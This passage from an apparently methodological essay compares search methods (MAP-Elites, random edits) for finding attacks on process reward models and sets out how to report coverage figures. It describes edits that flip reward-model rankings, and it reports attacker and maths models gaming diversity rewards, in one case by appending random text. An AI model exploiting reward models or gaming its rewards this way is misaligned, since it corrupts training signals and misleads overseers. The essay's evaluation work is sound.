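The formula is useful only if L is very small. If the most isolated attack is 50 edits from a tested one, severity can change by no more than 0.01 per edit to keep the limit at about 0.5. Real scores can change much faster than that. In *reWordBench* (2025), a leading reward model for whole answers reversed its ranking of two answers after a change of only a few words. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) found that changes that should not affect whether a solution is correct still shifted the scores of process reward models.

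A narrower guarantee is easier to obtain. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) studies filters that should keep all relevant items. A fixed program makes variants of each item, and the method limits how often the filter wrongly drops at least one variant of a relevant item. The guarantee applies only to variants from that program, much as an estimate of missing mass applies only to the method that drew the samples.

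### MAP-Elites against simpler searches

Shihab and Afrin also compared MAP-Elites with simpler ways of finding attacks on the Qwen model. Each method had 45 attempts per problem. The table gives exploit coverage in the original comparison and in a rerun on 54 of the problems:

| Method | Original comparison | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every cell | 48% | 48% |
| Random edits | 48% | 40% |
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 40% |
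| Searching only for the strongest attack | 12% | 18% |

On this grid, MAP-Elites did much better than a search for the single strongest attack, but never better than random edits or trying every cell. The gap between 48% and 40% is only two cells, which is too small to show that MAP-Elites is worse than random edits.

The size of the grid probably explains this. With 45 attempts and 25 cells, a program can try every cell and have 20 attempts left over. In an earlier run, MAP-Elites reached an average of about 18 cells per problem because it often returned to cells it had already filled. Choosing cells at random 45 times would reach about 21.

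Attacks from the archive were also no better for repair training than attacks found by other methods. Attacks succeeded on 8 of the 54 test problems before repair, and on 2 to 4, depending on the run, after training on attacks from the archive. After training on attacks from random edits, from trying every cell or from the search for the strongest attack, they succeeded on 2 in every run. Training on correct solutions alone did not change the number, so the benefit came from training on attacks, whichever method had found them.

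This was a weak test of whether variety helps repair, because all 20 of the archive's training attacks used the same kind of edit and so came from at most 5 of the 25 cells. Repair data from an archive with several kinds of successful attack might still work better, but nobody has tested that here.

Shihab and Afrin accordingly claim that the archive is useful as a record others can audit, since it lists which kinds of attack the search tried and where it found failures. They do not claim that MAP-Elites is better for search or repair. The archive does seem useful as a record, but the benefit comes from the grid. Sorting the results of random edits into the same 25 cells would produce an equally useful record.

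### When a search is worth running

On a small grid with named cells, the simplest approach is to ask the generator for several items in each cell and check which cells they land in. Ten requests for each of 200 cells is 2,000 requests, which most teams can afford. MAP-Elites took more than 4,000 evaluations to fill the made-up grid of 576 cells, while a program that visited each cell in turn would have needed 576.

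Guided search is more useful when there are far more possibilities than attempts. *Where World Models Break* (2026) looks for failures in world models, which predict how an environment will change. Each run could try only 64 of 12,016 candidate inputs, or about 0.5%. Random choice found a serious enough failure in 10.9% of runs, compared with 54.7% for a search that used earlier results to choose its next input. The search did not keep a quality-diversity archive, so the result supports guided search in general more than it supports MAP-Elites.

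*EliteReplay* uses MAP-Elites itself to search for different ways to write database queries. The search more than doubled the number of cells filled by an initial sample, and it found more distinct elites than ordinary sampling. It gives priority to approaches it has not yet stored, whereas ordinary sampling mostly repeats the approaches the model produces most often. Some of the gain may come just from naming an approach in the prompt, which also accounted for most of the benefit in the earlier poetry test.

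Guided search also depends on earlier finds helping to choose the next attempt. They help when a small change to a successful attack often gives another success, or when a variation on an idea can lead into an empty cell. Guided search has no advantage over random choice if successes are scattered at random. The safest way to test whether it helps is a pilot with equal budgets for both methods.

### Training for a high diversity score

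A diversity score is less trustworthy once a model has been trained to raise it, and *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that trained attacker models tend to game such scores.

The same happens with harmless tasks. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers to school maths problems and for variety among its responses. The model learned to add random text after a correct answer, which made its responses look different. When text unrelated to the question earned less credit, the model added text that was only superficially related. The problem did not occur when a reward model judged the quality of the whole response.

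A model can game coverage in a similar way, which is another reason not to use the training classifier for the final count. People should also read a sample of the ideas in the newly filled cells.

### What to report with a coverage figure

The table applies a list of what to report to the 100 safety proposals from the earlier example. The labelling check and the human baseline are invented:

| What to state | Example |
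|---|---|
| Axes | Topic and method, chosen before generation to guide funding |
| Bins | Five topics and four methods, with "other" left out of the count |
| Generator | The model's exact version, the full prompt and the temperature |
| Budget | 100 proposals, each from a fresh session, with no search |
| Labelling check | The classifier placed 186 of 200 human proposals correctly, and at least 8 of 10 in every cell |
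| Baseline | 100 human proposals fill 19 of the 20 cells |
| Kind of coverage | Cells with at least one proposal of any quality: 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Second set of axes | Who acts and when: 5 of 12 cells, or 42%, with none for governments |

The names of the empty cells belong beside the percentages.

For attacks, a report should also describe the judge, the threshold for success and the target, including any rule for combining the target's outputs. When Shihab and Afrin averaged the Qwen model's step scores, 44 attacks succeeded, but only one did when they used the lowest step score.

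Two coverage figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical analogy. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% on the old treatment survive for three, the figures do not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Similarly, visitation coverage for one generator and exploit coverage for another measure different things, so larger samples will not make them comparable.

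Diversity scores need the same care. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) calculates diversity from how well a language model predicts each response given the others. A stronger model can give the same responses a different score, so the score depends on the responses, the prompt and the scoring model. In unclear cases, the paper recommends showing how the measurement changes as responses are added, instead of giving one number for a chosen sample size. For the 100 proposals, reporting coverage after 25, 50 and 100 would show whether new proposals were still filling empty cells when sampling stopped.

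The second set of axes is most useful when the first gives a good result, which is also when it is easy to skip. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines models trained with methods meant to preserve variety in creative writing. Researchers usually judge such methods by differences in wording or embeddings. The paper instead compares how each story begins and how its emotions develop, and finds that the models still repeat the same few patterns.
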